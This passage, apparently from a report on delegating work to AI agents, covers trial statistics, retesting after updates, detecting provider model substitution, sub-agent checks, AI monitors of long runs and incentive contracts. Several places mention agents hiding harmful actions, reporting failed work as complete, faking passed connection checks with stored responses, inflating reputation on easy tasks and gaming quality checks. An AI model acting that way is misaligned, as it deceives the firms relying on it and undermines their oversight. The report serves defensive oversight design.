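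These comparisons provide little evidence about reliability, because people rarely give an agent the same real job five times. The differences between kinds of task at OpenAI suggest that some failures in use are predictable, so a firm can learn which work not to delegate. But these differences don't show whether an agent that is consistent in repeated tests will also be consistent at work.

Even less is known about whether tests predict disposition. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks measure behaviour only in a realistic simulation of use. METR surveyed workers about what permissions they give AI systems, how they review the work, and whether a system has ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide it, but its report doesn't analyse the answers. They could show how often users notice such behaviour, but not how often they miss it.

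How closely the test matched the job made a large difference in METR's study, where passing the same kind of test was a much weaker sign of usable work at pytest than at scikit-learn. A trial on the firm's own tasks should reflect such differences better than a public benchmark can. However, none of these studies follows agents from a firm's trial into later work, so the case for trusting a trial more rests on how closely it resembles the job.

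## Starting small, watching and testing again

A firm can gather the evidence those studies lack by keeping records after it starts to delegate. The first weeks of real work then extend the trial, and their terms depend on how the trial went.

### When the evidence falls short

Suppose an agent did 15 of 20 trial jobs acceptably. If the firm considered every success rate equally likely before the trial, the next job has a (15 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 73% chance of success, which is below the 82% required without review. The firm can give the table to its engineer instead, for a gain of $400, or change the terms until 73% is good enough.

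The $100 review that catches 80% of failures lowers the required rate to 68%, and delegating the table is then worth $468. The firm could also keep the old database running for six months so that staff can reverse mistakes. If an undetected failure then costs $500 instead of $2,000, the required rate falls to 63% without any review, and delegating is worth $541 minus the cost of keeping the database.

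Tighter permissions also limit damage. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes work an agent get access only for the length of the task, and only to particular operations, such as reading certain rows. If it starts to behave suspiciously, its access should end at once.

For a long job, the firm can add checkpoints. Take the four linked tables again, with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each one and four times the single-table costs, value and loss. Review costs $100 a table and catches 80% of failures, and the engineer redoes whatever the reviewer rejects:

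| Arrangement for four linked tables | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Agent, no review | −$327 |
| Engineer does everything | $1,600 |
| Agent, one review at the end | $1,914 |
| Agent, review after each table | $2,276 |

Checkpoints let the engineer redo only the faulty table and have the agent continue from a correct one, instead of redoing all four tables if a single review at the end shows that the job failed.

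Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for where to split a job, which they call contract-first decomposition. The principal delegates a piece of work only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divides it further. They add that pieces can become too small to delegate, because agreeing terms and checking results can take more effort than a small task is worth. They haven't tested their framework.

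### What a record of accepted jobs adds

The firm can also begin with work where failures would do little harm and widen the agent's role as its record grows. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. A little-trusted agent might face mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention.

Suppose an agent scored exactly 16 in the 20-job trial, which left a 72% chance that it was good (succeeds on 90% of jobs) rather than poor (60%). The firm gives it ten more tables of the same kind and reviews them all. The reviewer misses a fifth of failures, so he or she accepts 92% of a good agent's tables and 68% of a poor agent's. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 0.92 / 0.68 = 1.35, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25.

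| Tables accepted out of ten | Chance the agent is good | Chance the next table succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 89% |
| 9 | 91% | 87% |
| 8 | 64% | 79% |
| 7 | 25% | 67.5% |

With nine or ten acceptances, the agent meets the required rate for unreviewed work, though review would still save more than it costs. With eight, the firm should delegate only with review. With seven, the agent falls just short of the 67.9% required even with review, assuming a caught failure is worth nothing.

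Easy jobs are much less informative. Suppose a good agent succeeds on 99% of easy tables and a poor one on 97%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the agent is good by only about 1.02, so 50 in a row raise the chance from 72% to 85%. Three accepted tables of ordinary difficulty would raise it slightly more. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A cautious firm can likewise overrate an agent by giving it only such tasks.

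Low-stakes work can still be difficult. The firm could have the agent move the hardest tables into a copy of the database that nobody uses yet. This tests ability properly, but it is weaker evidence of disposition if the agent can tell the work is unimportant.

Research on self-driving cars shows that a long record can add little once conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how confident an assessor can be in a car after it has driven without failure in one setting and then in another. In one example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting give a confidence of 0.844 with no earlier record and about 0.899 with 1,000 earlier scenarios. More earlier scenarios would barely raise that figure, because its ceiling depends on the assessor's assumptions. The new setting in this example was milder than the old one, with adverse conditions in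 9% of scenarios instead of 14%.

Aviation offers a way to decide how quickly to widen an agent's role. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that test flights can't show that an aircraft type will fly safely for its whole lifetime, which might include hundreds of millions of flights. Regulators initially need confidence only that a small fleet will fly safely for the first six months. That fleet's record then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

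A firm can apply the same idea to batches of jobs. If it considered every success rate equally likely at the start and has seen n successes in a row, the chance that the next m jobs all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

To keep that chance at 90%, a firm can delegate two more jobs after 17 successes, five after 44 and ten after 89. Aircraft makers can move faster because they have other reasons to trust the software, such as how they developed it. The formula also assumes that the new jobs are like the old ones. If the firm makes the jobs longer and grants new permissions at the same time, it won't know which change caused any new failures.

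### When a test result goes out of date

A test result applies to one agent under one set of conditions, so the firm should decide in advance which changes will lead to a new test:

| Change | Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or harness | Any change to them | The original trial jobs, if they are still private |
| The provider serves a different model | A failed identity check, or a sudden change in speed, cost or style | Private jobs, sent as ordinary work |
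| The firm's systems or needs change | A new data source, kind of job or acceptance standard, or too many recent rejections | Fresh jobs from the new conditions |
| The agent uses other agents | A new sub-agent, or a new model behind an old one | The sub-agent's task alone, then a full run |

After an update, a 20-job test with a pass mark of 16 would catch a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60% about 95% of the time. It would miss a fall to 80% about 63% of the time. The firm should therefore keep reviewing the new version's work for a while, even if it passes.

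An update can improve an agent's ability but worsen its conduct, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a firm should also repeat its tests of disposition. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to use a car's safe driving before a software change as evidence of its safety afterwards. One requires assuming that the change was an improvement, which a firm can't take for granted.

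For changes in its own work, the firm can watch how often the reviewer rejects a job. But if it looks after every job, a run of bad luck will eventually resemble a decline. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, use a running score that allows for this. The score E starts at 1, and after each job the firm multiplies it by

1 + λ(s₀ − s),

where s is 1 if the reviewer accepts the job and 0 otherwise, s₀ is the expected acceptance rate, and λ determines how much each result counts. To distinguish an acceptance rate of 92% from one of 68%, the best λ is about 3.26. Each rejection then multiplies the score by 4, and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.74.

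If the agent's true acceptance rate stays at 92% or above, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the firm checks it. Three rejections in the first six jobs would raise the score to about 26 and trigger a new test. A long run of acceptances pushes the score so low that it is slow to reach 20 if the agent later gets worse, so the firm should restart the score from time to time, even though this causes a few more false alarms.

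### When the provider serves a different model

A provider can also change the model without telling its customers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. To cut costs or cope with heavy demand, the provider might switch to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. To detect a substitution, an auditor tests whether the service's replies follow the same probability distribution as replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model.

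The text of a model's replies is often not enough to identify which version is running. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They cite earlier work in which the same method identified unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

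Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next piece of text is, are better evidence of which model is running, but some providers don't release them. Special hardware could certify the model's identity if providers adopted it.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost check for customers who buy model access through an intermediary, or relay. The check compares the relay's replies with a fingerprint of the claimed model and estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute. It covers 16 models from ten families. The auditor needs a trustworthy source of the real model to make the fingerprint.

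A dishonest provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. A firm should therefore run its checks through its normal account, using private jobs that look like the rest of its work. The provider could also replace the model only some of the time. If 30% of jobs went to a model with a 60% success rate and the rest to one with a 90% rate, the average success rate would be 81%, slightly below the rate the firm requires for work done without review.

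Quantised copies keep much of the original's ability, so the difference may not matter for a single reply but could over a long run. Under the simple compounding model, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 82% of 200-step jobs, compared with 67% at 99.8% per step.

### Sub-agents nobody tested

An agent may pass part of its job to another agent, which may pass part of that to a third. The firm tested only the first agent, and may have done so with different helpers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the work of the one below it and send a signed report up the chain. The firm would check both its own agent's work and that this agent had verified the rest.

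A signature identifies a report's author but doesn't guarantee that the report is correct, and the agents in Zeng and colleagues' projects often reported failed work as complete. Before relying on such reports, a firm should test how well its agent catches errors, for example by giving it sub-agents' work with known faults.

Each agent should also pass on only the permissions that the sub-task requires. The sub-agent that formats phone numbers doesn't need access to refunds. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability "firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Accepting responsibility means little unless the agent's owner can pay for the damage, so the contract should name the owner.

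### Watching a long run

Screening can show how often an agent tends to go wrong, but the firm has to watch the work to see whether the agent is going wrong on the current job. A week-long run produces far more messages and tool results than most people can read, so the firm may need another AI model to monitor it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors of software work. In one test, they cut off the records of 100 real coding sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to find the decision that most needed the user's attention and cite the evidence for it. Depending on the model, it cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

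Longer records were harder. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third, where the median record had about 86,000 tokens. A week-long run could easily have many times more.

Another test is closer to the firm's fear about status codes. The researchers changed how each of 100 software projects behaved in five ways, so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. Kimi K3 scored 0.69 out of 1 for explaining what had changed, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.125.

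Sun and colleagues organise the record into a graph to help monitors. For a coding session, a program groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, links related groups, and keeps a reference to the original evidence. With this graph, the monitors cited correct evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions. The average for the three models rose by about 11 points in the longest third of sessions.

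The graph also helped in five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the agent's connection checks had passed because it reused stored responses and never contacted the live service, and the monitor reported this to the user. Five chosen cases don't show how often that would happen in ordinary use. In the 100-session test, each monitor was also told that there was a decision to find, so those scores don't measure false alarms, which the researchers examined separately.

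People stop paying attention to alarms when too many are false. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine steps proceed and asking for a person's judgement when stakes or uncertainty are high. The response should also depend on whether the mistake can be undone. If the agent has spoiled a copy of a table, the firm can automatically give the task to another agent. If the agent is about to delete the original, the system should stop it immediately or call a person.

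### Contracts the client can stop

The firm may also want a contract that gives the provider a reason to keep using the promised model. Velasevic and colleagues show that many ordinary payment schemes fail if the client can leave at any time. A flat fee gives the provider no reason to use the more expensive model.

Paying for each success can also fail if the client leaves after the first one. The provider then gets only one payment and needs 1/p attempts on average to earn it, where p is the model's success rate. On a small set of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much. Sonnet was much cheaper per success, so the provider would prefer it. Paying only for a perfect record fails when the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid.

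The solution bases payment on M, the probability of the observed results under the cheaper model divided by their probability under the promised one. The client pays a fixed sum B if M is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. If the acceptance rate is 92% for the promised model and 68% for the cheaper one, the client pays when at least 4.6 jobs are accepted for every one rejected.

The required sum B is the highest value, over all the ways the client might stop, of

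extra cost of the better model / difference between the two models' records,

where the difference is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. For a client that stops after one job, the difference is 0.92 − 0.68 = 0.24. If the better model costs the provider $40 more per job, B must be at least $167.

An honest provider can lose its payment if the client leaves after an unlucky rejection. Raising the limit on M from 1 to 20 keeps that risk at or below 5%, but requires a larger B. The model also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms, and that the provider chooses between only two policies. A contract that deters the use of one cheap model may not deter the use of another. In the researchers' test, though, a contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5 deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

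The right to stop the agent limits future losses, but it doesn't repair the tables the agent has already moved. It also helps little if the firm takes months to discover wrongly attached orders.

### Paying for selective checks

Thorough checks on every job may cost more than they save. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a client who sees a cheap signal first and then decides whether to pay for a better one. In the migration, a script could count rows, and an engineer could compare records by hand if the counts looked wrong.

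In one of their examples, the cheap signal is the length of an answer and the expensive one is a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client checks only the short answers. The client pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for a short answer that loses, and $0.03 for a long answer. This leaves the client with $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without selective checks. The result depends on the assumption that a winning answer is worth $2, and the models are old.

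Selective checking doesn't always help. If good work is worth $2 to the client, costs the provider $1 to produce and costs the client $1 to check, the client gains nothing. The best contract can also be very hard to compute, unless there are few models to choose from or the two signals are independent.

The client could instead check jobs at random, for example checking 10% of them and paying $10 for each good one it finds, or checking 1% and paying $100. The provider's expected pay is the same either way, but fewer checks save the client money, so in theory the client should keep making checks rarer and payments larger. No real provider would accept an enormous payment that almost never comes. Saig and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that a check can only reduce the payment, or by not letting the client commit to a checking rate.

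A provider may control how long a model works on each job as well as which model it uses. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give the provider a share α of the value of its output. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x according to

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is now the model's highest possible accuracy and k is how quickly it gets there. The provider stops adding tokens when its share of the extra value no longer covers their cost. It switches to the better model only if its share is large enough.

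For example, suppose the cheap model can reach 70% accuracy and the better one 95%. The provider needs more than 1% of the value to run the cheap model and more than 4% to run the better one. It will use the better model only if its share is at least about 36%, which gives 84% accuracy. According to the theoretical model, the firm should offer 10% and accept 63% accuracy from the cheap model, because the firm then keeps slightly more of the value. But this calculation treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable and ignores the $2,000 loss from an undetected failure. A firm that needs an 82% success rate should offer the larger share or use its engineer.

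Sreenivas and Larson calibrated their model on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where accuracy is easy to measure. They also assume that the provider's costs are public and its tasks are similar. All these contracts depend on a trustworthy measure of quality. If an agent passes the checks by gaming them, its provider collects the full payment, and the firm has no reason to stop the contract.
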